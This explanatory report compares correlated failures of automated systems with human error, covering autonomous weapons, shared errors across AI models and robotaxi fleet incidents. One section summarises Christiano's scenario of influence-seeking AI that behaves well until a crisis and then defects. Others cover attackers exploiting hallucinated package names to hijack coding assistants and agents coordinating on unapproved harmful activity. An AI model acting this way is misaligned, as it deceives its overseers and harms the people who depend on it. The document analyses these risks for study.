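Scharre concedes that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one that people control. But a whole fleet could fail in the same way at the same time, killing civilians, escalating a crisis or attacking its own side across the entire front. People also kill civilians and their own comrades by mistake, sometimes many at once, but Scharre sees the variety of their errors as a natural protection against mass failure.

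The report contains no measurements of how much human errors vary, and some of its own cases suggest that variety also has a drawback. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack. He judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and correctly reported a malfunction instead. A different officer might have followed the rules. Variety makes it unlikely that every officer will make the same mistake, but when one officer's decision could start a war, variety also makes the outcome depend on who is on duty.

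People can also share bad habits. Scharre cites a US Army investigation that criticised the crews of the Patriot air defence system for "trusting the system without question". Crews with the same training and the same trust in a machine may well approve the same wrong target.

Another of Scharre's arguments does not depend on correlation. If a weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of attacking each friendly aircraft it encounters, and it encounters them millions of times in a war, it could shoot down hundreds of them. This is true whether the failures are scattered or simultaneous. It would also be true of human crews with the same error rate, so the argument is a good reason to distrust small probabilities but not to prefer human operators.

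*Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, an earlier Defense One article that makes much of the same case, describes hypothetical self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90 percent, but a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remain. Those deaths would be especially hard to accept. But if they happened one at a time, the cars would still be much safer than people. The argument about correlated failure applies only if many of the cars could crash together.

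### The person as a circuit breaker

Scharre compares a person who must approve each attack to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. In Perrow's terms, the wait for approval loosens the coupling between one attack and the next. A fault can still cause a wrong attack, but someone has a chance to intervene before it causes a long series of them.

Scharre accepts that the operator may not notice anything wrong until after the first failure, and that a person in the loop is therefore better at limiting damage than at preventing the first mistake. People were in the loop when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but they stopped the system before it could shoot down more.

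Limiting the damage from each unit does not fully limit the damage from a fleet. In the example of the 40 drones, every operator might approve one wrong target in the same minute, and 40 friendly radars would be destroyed before anyone had seen a result. Approval protects a fleet much better if its units act one after another, or if news of the first mistake reaches the other operators quickly.

Some tasks also leave too little time for human approval. At least 30 countries have rocket and missile defences that can fire without waiting for a person, because a large attack could overwhelm human operators. Scharre accepts the need for these weapons, which people supervise and can physically switch off. He thinks the case for offensive weapons that nobody can supervise is much weaker, since armed forces can often keep a limited radio link to a person nearby.

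UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) is more sceptical about people as a safeguard. It followed a meeting of experts that included Borrie and Scharre, and concludes that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. Aerospace research had shown that more autonomy can make the operator's job harder, because an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing must work it out in time to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described a similar problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). The two positions are compatible if the operator only has to stop a failure from continuing, but not if safety depends on preventing the first failure.

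### AI safety

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, extended the idea from weapons to whole societies in the essay "What failure looks like" (2019). In one of its scenarios, people hand more and more work to AI systems, some of which have learned to seek influence. These systems behave well at first because that is the best way to gain influence. People notice and correct small failures, but society eventually depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure.

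A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then cause a few systems to misbehave. The disruption pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in, so they start to fail too. Systems that seek influence also lose their reason to behave well, because they can now gain more from the catastrophe than from cooperating with people.

Scharre argues that units fail together because they share a flaw. Christiano's systems could have many different designs and still fail together, because their circumstances and incentives change at the same time. Christiano adds that society could survive such a failure while people still knew how to do the work, but that the same failure might be permanent once they no longer did. This is a scenario rather than a forecast based on data. It is less optimistic about people than Scharre's report, because Christiano expects widespread human failures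 to make the catastrophe worse as fear spreads and ordinary incentives break down.

Anthropic compares its Claude AI models with human employees in the constitution it wrote for them. The constitution sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the models, and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it a crucial part of training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith consider what a model should do if it finds evidence during a task that the business it is working for is committing a massive fraud. They want it to be more cautious about acting on its own than a human employee with similar evidence might be.

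Askell and Carlsmith prefer that the model raise concerns or decline to continue, and reserve independent action for cases with overwhelming evidence and extremely high stakes. Their reasons are that the model often knows less about the situation than a person would, may be unable to check the facts or consult a colleague, and may be the target of deliberate deception. They do not argue that it reasons worse, though it can talk itself into something harmful through a series of plausible steps. Because it operates at scale, its "errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct.

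Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. So forged documents that fool one copy will probably fool many others, whereas a forger who fools one accountant has to start again with the next. An employee who mistakenly reports a business to the police harms one business, but a model that tends to make such reports could harm thousands.

Shared weights can also be an advantage. Askell and Carlsmith observe that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that enough refusals can stop them. AI could remove this protection by doing those people's work, so they want Claude to refuse as a conscientious soldier might. Some soldiers obey an unlawful order and others refuse, but copies of one model are more likely to all obey or all refuse. A well-trained refusal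 therefore protects people everywhere the model runs, though any way around it may work on every copy.

Copying can also make correction easier. Askell and Carlsmith give high priority to people's ability to find and correct a model's harmful values or mistaken beliefs before they spread. This oversight applies to the model as a whole and doesn't require a person to approve each action. Once developers find and fix a flaw, they can replace every copy, which is much quicker than retraining a thousand employees. But the flaw may already have caused harm by the time they find it.

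### The premises of the argument

The claim that machines with fewer errors can be more dangerous than people depends on these premises:

- A single fault or situation can make a large share of the machines fail within a short time.
- People who do the same task under the same conditions make much more varied errors.
- Simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of scattered ones.
- This extra harm outweighs the benefit of the machines' lower error rate.

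A person in the loop could be worthwhile even if human errors are not very varied, since one attentive operator is enough to stop a machine. But relying on people as the safeguard requires further premises:

- The machine leaves the operator enough time to understand a failure and act.
- The operator does not make the same mistake as the machine or simply trust its output.
- When many machines act at once, news of the first failure reaches the other operators in time.
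- Varied machines or automatic limits could not give the same protection at lower cost.
- The harm that people prevent is worth the time and money that their approval costs.

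## Why do AI systems make the same mistakes as one another?

Copies of one AI model make the same mistakes because they have the same weights. Models from different developers also share mistakes, though less completely. Their developers train them on similar data, they often receive the same information, and they react to one another's actions. The causes differ in how far they reach:

| Cause | Systems that can fail together |
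|---|---|
| Identical weights | Copies of one model |
| Simultaneous updates | Usually copies of one model, but also any systems that share the updated software |
| Shared training data and components | Models from different developers |
| Shared inputs | All systems that receive them |
| Shared cloud services | All systems that run on them |
| Transferable attacks | All models with the same weakness |
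| Reactions to one another | All systems acting in the same market or network |

### Copies of one model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software picks one at random, favouring the likelier words, and repeats this for each word, so two copies that receive the same question can give different answers. But the probabilities come from the model's weights, which are the same in every copy. If a model has a 0.9 probability of answering a certain question wrongly, about 900 of 1,000 copies will get it wrong, even though each copy makes its random choices independently.

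Eckhardt and Lee's formula for separately written programs also applies to copies of one model, with θ(x) as the probability that a copy fails on input x. Suppose two models each give wrong answers 1 percent of the time. The first has a 1 percent chance of failing on every question, so two of its copies fail together on one question in 10,000. The second always fails on one question in 100 and never on the rest, so two of its copies fail together on one question in 100. With random sampling, copies of the first model usually fail on different questions, but copies of the second still fail on the same ones.

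Real models make some errors that vary when they are asked the same question again and others that they repeat. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer each question 15 times with random sampling. They called a wrong default answer a self-consistent error if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning. Among nine models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more.

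Self-consistent errors are also hard to catch. A common way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. When Tan and colleagues tried this on a small Llama model answering science questions, the method scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied but 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can make copies of the same model fail less often but in more similar ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. On one set of maths problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51 percent of the time with reasoning and 38 percent without it. Reasoning raised this figure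 in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of questions and two sizes of model. It also made errors rarer, with the share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's eight answers were correct falling from 37 to 14 percent.

An update can make many copies of an AI system start failing at the same time. If a developer releases new weights or new standing instructions that handle some input badly, every updated copy has the fault, including copies that handled the same input correctly the day before. Products from different developers can also start failing together if they share a piece of software and its maker releases a faulty version.

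### What different models share

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, with similar methods, and sometimes start from another company's model or train on its output. Models trained separately can therefore learn the same mistake if it is common in the text, or handle the same situation badly if it rarely appears there.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants to get their car washed 50 metres from home and asks whether to walk or drive. Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking because the distance was so short, overlooking that the car has to be there. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 questions of this type, each with an impossible plan hidden among distracting numbers, and tested 12 models on them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 55 percent of the time, and eight models avoided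 it less than 30 percent of the time.

These rates do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that made a model fail. But questions chosen because one model failed them also caused models from many companies to fail. The models could often produce the relevant knowledge when asked without the distracting details, but they shared a tendency to calculate with whatever numbers a question contained.

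Researchers often cannot tell which shared feature caused a shared mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge that grade work against written criteria. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model from another company. This could be due to similar training, criteria that every judge applied too literally, or conventions that the human graders followed without writing them down. The data were not sufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

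Systems that share no training data or design can still fail together if they all rely on the same false report. They also stop together if they run in the same data centre and it loses power. A power loss is not a mistake by any of the systems, but the people who depend on them are no better off than if it were.

An attacker can look for an input that makes one model fail, then use it on others that have learned the same habit. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) studied coding assistants that are asked to download a software project by name and have to work out who owns it. The underlying models invented an owner for 92 percent of recent popular projects, and the invented names carried over into commercial coding assistants. An attacker can register some of these names and so control what the assistants download.

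*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which tests newer models for invented names of software packages, compares this with an older trick. Attackers have long registered names one or two letters away from a real package's name to catch people who mistype it. This works only because many people make the same typing errors, so human mistakes can also be predictable enough to exploit.

Attacks are especially important for simultaneous failure because the attacker chooses the time. An accidental fault may affect different systems months apart, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it in all the systems that share it at once. The attacker also looks for an input that makes most systems fail, so the average similarity between models can understate the danger.

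Finally, systems can fail together because they respond to one another. If one trading program sells, the price falls, and other programs may sell in response. Each sale can be reasonable by itself. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, as an example of similar programs acting in step.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

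In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
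|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9 percent of such questions, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, as did models with the same architecture, and so did more accurate models. The size of these effects differed between the leaderboards. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing an architecture added about 8. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, that added about 5. On HELM, the same difference in accuracy added more than 13 points and sharing a company only 2. (HELM includes many proprietary models whose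 architecture is unknown.)

Kim and colleagues also tested how such agreement could affect job applicants. They had 20 language models rate CVs, then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used the language models, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so part of this agreement could be correct.

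The leaderboard figures leave out how often both models are wrong in the first place. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate two quantities:

Rate of shared wrong answers = J × E

J is the share of questions both models get wrong, out of those at least one gets wrong. E is the share of the questions both get wrong on which they give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' 60 percent measures E. If two models each fail on 10 percent of questions, J is about 5 percent (0.01 ÷ 0.19) when they fail independently and 100 percent when they always fail on the same questions.

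J usually matters more for the risk of a whole fleet failing at once. Two cars that misread the same junction and crash have both failed, even if one swerved left and the other right. E matters when models' answers are put to a vote or one model is used to check another, because if two models make different mistakes, their disagreement at least shows that something is wrong.

E can be high even when J is low. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Most of these errors were therefore specific to one model. But even 9.6 percent could be well above chance if the Llama model rarely makes such errors on other questions.

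### Similarity and capability

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right on 81 percent of questions even if their errors were independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

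Expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared, but answered independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, independence would make them both right 64 percent of the time and give the same wrong answer about 1.3 percent of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

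Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On both sets of questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and an unusual architecture did not seem to reduce it much. The study doesn't establish why this happens, and it covers only multiple-choice questions.

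Tieman and Markou more recently studied 38 models from 20 providers. They measured how differently two models write by testing how well their answers to 100 open-ended prompts compress together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, but the association was modest, about −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. They think one reason for the modest association is that today's models have little diversity, perhaps because developers use similar data and architectures or train their models on one another's output.

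### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Even two models with nothing in common would tend to fail on the same hard questions, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) repeated the leaderboard analyses, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Goel and colleagues had found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, but they were checking how similarity changes with capability and did not adjust the similarity measure itself for difficulty.

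However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard, so adjusting for difficulty hides the shared error. They demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which appeared almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, but the correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models also formed two clusters that matched their origins better than their accuracy or subject strengths. Jo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the similarity there is real.

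Machines may fail together because a situation is hard for everyone or because they share a blind spot. The cause makes no difference to a fleet's worst day, but it matters a great deal when comparing machines with people. If a situation is hard for everyone, human operators will probably fail in it too, so replacing the machines with people gives little protection. The case for human operators depends on situations that are hard for machines and easy for humans, such as the trip to the car wash. Leaderboards that record only models' answers cannot show how common these situations are.

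### Trading agents in a simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross and colleagues, examines trading decisions rather than answers to exam questions. Seven language models each decided how to trade in 64 scenarios, which varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. The researchers averaged five decisions per model for each scenario. They then removed the part of those averages that responded to the gap between price and value, and measured how strongly the remainder was correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models.

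Pairs of models with higher average capability were more strongly correlated. Average capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 48 to 58 percent of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the measure of capability, but only capability was a significant predictor. Because of these correlations, averaging the decisions of any number of models would remove only about half of the variance in this part of their behaviour.

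The result for capability agrees with the leaderboard studies, but the result for providers is weak evidence. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. Kim and colleagues had far more pairs and did find an effect. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations and the statistical results look more certain than they are. Ross and colleagues note that the behaviour left over after the correction could include sensible responses to other information, so it was not necessarily wrong.

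In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues built a market for a single share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely when more copies took part, so agreement among the copies was an advantage as long as they were right.

The researchers then gave every copy eight false comments per round claiming that the information about the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were language models, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 42 to 68 percent of the language models' trades pushed the price towards the true value, depending on the model, whereas all of them had done so with neutral comments.

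The experiment shows how a shared input can turn similar behaviour into a shared failure, but not that people would have done better. Noise traders cannot be misled because they read nothing, but human traders given the same unanimous advice might have followed it too. Each market also contained copies of only one model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted the advice.

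### From shared mistakes to simultaneous failures

In a benchmark, every model gets the same questions, but in ordinary use systems meet different situations at different times. Suppose 1,000 assistants all fail on a certain kind of question, and each receives one such question a year. They will produce about three failures a day, spread through the year, even though they all share the same fault. But if a news event leads half of their users to ask the question on the same morning, 500 assistants will fail together.

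Linking benchmark results to simultaneous failures requires knowing at least three more things: how often many systems meet the triggering situation within a short time, whether the model still fails when it has tools, instructions and checks around it, and how quickly someone notices a failure and stops the other systems. Most benchmark studies measure none of these.

Some research in 2026 has begun to examine models that carry out tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) generated 347 test environments and collected 1,244 failures. In some, the agent planned an action but never carried it out, or treated a task as finished once it had passed it to a person. Agents shared more kinds of failure when they were versions of the same model, or the same model running in different software. This supports the idea that models that fail in similar ways when answering questions also do so when carrying out tasks,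 at least if they are closely related.

*DeployBench* (2026) tested five models on getting published research software to run. All five failed on 19 tasks, and some but not all failed on another 31, so 95 of the 181 failed attempts were on tasks that no model completed. Those tasks involved an average of 3.5 separate problems, compared with 2.6 for the tasks with mixed results, which suggests that they were harder. Part of that difference may arise because five failed attempts can reveal more problems than two or three. As with the leaderboards, difficulty could account for much of the overlap in failures.

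Researchers set the tasks in these tests. One case outside a benchmark is the 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tieman and Markou describe hundreds of AI agents coordinating on harmful activity that no operator had approved, with few refusing. A thousand employees would probably have included more objectors, but nobody has tested this. Because the agents were also working with one another, we can't tell from this incident how much of the failure came from their similarity and how much from their communication.

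Better evidence would come from operating records that give the time, cause and software version for each failure, and the number of similar systems that met the same situation without failing. Robotaxis are a promising source because each company runs many nearly identical vehicles on public roads, where people notice if several stop at once.

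## What do robotaxi fleets show beside human drivers?

Robotaxis allow an unusually direct comparison between machines and people because they do the same job as human drivers, on the same streets and at the same times. Both have to cope with the same power cut or road closure. US companies must report their robotaxis' crashes to the federal government, and police records provide a human crash rate for comparison.

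Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had about 3,000 cars by early 2026. The Chinese company Baidu runs a similar service called Apollo Go.

### Crash rates

People and robotaxi companies don't report the same crashes. Until 2025, a company had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers.

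*Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), dealt with this problem by using the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded about a quarter, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver on board. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough mileage data.

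Waymo's 64 crashes in about 50 million miles come to 1.28 per million miles. People driving in the same areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both figures exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles but also leaves out freeways. The company raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32 percent go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the data.

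| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction compared with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million, to 2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million, to 2024 | Any injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% | about 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% | about 85–99% |

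(The intervals for Waymo's figures are approximate. They follow from its crash counts if the human rate is treated as exactly known.)

The two sources count injury crashes differently but find almost the same ratio between the rate for Waymo's cars and the rate for human drivers. Waymo's figures for both are more than twice as high as those of Teoh and colleagues. Results vary more by city. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

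These injury comparisons call for caution partly because a robotaxi is often empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied driverless cars from several companies and found that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. A rough correction using Jang's figures would lower the IIHS study's reduction in injury crashes from 81 percent to about 70 percent, which is still large.

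The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly addresses this. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety aids. Waymo knows of no public mileage data for a similar comparison with sober drivers or professional taxi drivers.

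The IIHS study is too small to compare deaths. Companies reported no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the period, but at the human rate Waymo would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

Baidu's founder, Robin Li, also said in November 2026 that the safety record of the company's cars was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Testing the company's own claim would require crash counts, mileage and a human crash rate for the same streets, as in the IIHS study.

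All these figures are averages, so you can learn little from them about a fleet's worst days. In early 2026, Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week. At the rate in the IIHS study, they would have about five police-reportable crashes in that distance, spread over several cities. A car that stops in a traffic lane and blocks an ambulance doesn't count as a crash unless something hits it, so crash rates can miss failures in which many cars stop at once.

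### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Drivers learn to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Waymo programs its cars to do the same, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it crosses.

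A Waymo director testified that the cars handled the early part of the blackout without much trouble but sent more and more requests as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the remote workers could not keep up, and cars stood still while waiting for answers.

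*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars could be smaller because some may have stopped more than once. More than 60 cars had to be moved by hand.

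At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Waymo has a phone line for emergency services, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The disruption lasted into the next day. Waymo did not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

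Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Each car's request was reasonable by itself, but the blackout prompted many cars to ask at once, and they all relied on the same group of people. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026).

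A made-up example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, who take half a minute to answer each request. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every two hours, so about four workers are busy at any moment and cars hardly ever wait.

Suppose a blackout makes each car ask for help again after every two minutes of driving. The 20 workers can answer 40 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 25 minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for the other 23. Doubling the staff would cut each stop to about ten and a half minutes. Ending the queue would take at least 200 workers, which is ten times as many as the company has and about 50 times as many as are busy on an ordinary day.

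The real queue may have been worse than a staff shortage alone would produce. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspects that the industry has poor systems for deciding which requests to answer first. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a request from a car in the middle of a jam would not have freed it. Smith also notes that a blackout that took down wireless networks would have left the cars with no remote help.

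Human drivers were stuck in traffic too. Police directed vehicles at some junctions, and officials advised residents to stay at home. Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the outage and the dark signals. Its cars record every stop, but no similar record exists for human drivers, so nobody knows how often they blocked a junction or an ambulance. However, human drivers did not need a remote worker's permission to cross a junction, so they could not all get stuck in the same queue for approval.

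Waymo responded by making its cars less dependent on people. During a regional power cut, the company can now tell the whole fleet about the outage so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation. This removes the bottleneck but also a human check, so if the software misjudges a certain kind of junction, many cars could make the same mistake before anyone notices. Even if all 7,000 crossings were safe, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300, and people had confirmed some of those crossings.

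Since July 2026, California law has also required companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. This should help a firefighter facing a stalled car, but it doesn't shorten the queue of cars waiting for help.

### Apollo Go in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, a large city in central China. Police said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Firstpost. The first reports came at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), which puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024. If the fleet was still about that size, about a tenth of it stopped.

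Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stopped on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

The passengers had trouble getting help. One saw a message saying staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger then pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. Another passenger, whose emergency calls were repeatedly cut off, needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

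Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The police's preliminary finding was only a "system failure". A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the incident to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were. The agent who answered the SOS call also blamed a network fault. This explanation is plausible, but we cannot tell why only some cars stopped without a technical report.

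If a lost connection was the cause, the cars may have done what their designers intended. When one car has a fault, stopping is often the safest response, since other traffic can get around it and a recovery crew can collect it. Stopping a hundred cars on busy roads at once is much less safe. The designers of Ariane 5's navigation units had also planned for one failure at a time.

Human drivers in Wuhan could carry on because they didn't need a connection to a data centre. Some made mistakes and ran into the stationary robotaxis, so people and machines together caused some of the damage. Police officers helped free passengers whom Baidu's staff had not reached.

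Baidu suspended the service throughout the city on 1 April. The passengers' ordeal had lasted a couple of hours at most, but the service did not resume until early August, and then only in some outer districts.

China has since drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses this kind of failure. The version for final approval was finished on 16 June 2026. If a car's connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must control the car sensibly and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

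A car that met this requirement could still pull over and stop, but it should not stop in a traffic lane just because it had lost its connection. The rule would also help when a support centre is overloaded, provided that "fails" includes answering too late. It would not protect against a fault in the driving software, which the cars rely on even more when remote help is unavailable.

### Waymo on the freeway

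Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that restrictions and corrective measures followed, and that the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to deal with the problem. A recall for a fault in driving software usually means updating the software.

In November, three Waymo cars entered the same active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car seemed to try to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway. Effective 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban was to last until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem.

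Waymo also paused its freeway service elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had made the company stop freeway rides in California.

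Unlike the San Francisco and Wuhan failures, this one involved only a few cars at a time. The likely shared cause is software that does not reliably recognise closed roads, a weakness that shows only when a car reaches a closure. Three cars entered one closure, which suggests they made the same mistake, though the DMV's public statement doesn't explain how it happened. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries at the site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but the crews working there were in danger.

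People also drive into roadworks, but the DMV did not say how often they enter similar closures, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars do so more often per mile. The crash comparisons can't show this either, because they exclude freeways.

The fault had still not been corrected by the time of the ban in November, nearly six months after the incidents in May. A software update quickly gives every car the same fix, but that fix may not work. Roadworks also vary, so software that handles one closure correctly may fail at another.

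It takes many trials to confirm that a fix for a rare error works. Suppose cars wrongly entered one in every 1,000 closures they met before an update. After the update, they would have to pass about 3,000 closures without a mistake to give 95 percent confidence that the error rate had fallen. Trying an update on a few cars first limits the harm if it makes things worse, but a few cars take longer to meet that many closures.

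Regulators can also act on the whole fleet at once. A single order removed all of Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, but no practical order could remove every human driver who tends to misread construction signs.

### Comparing the benefits with the failures

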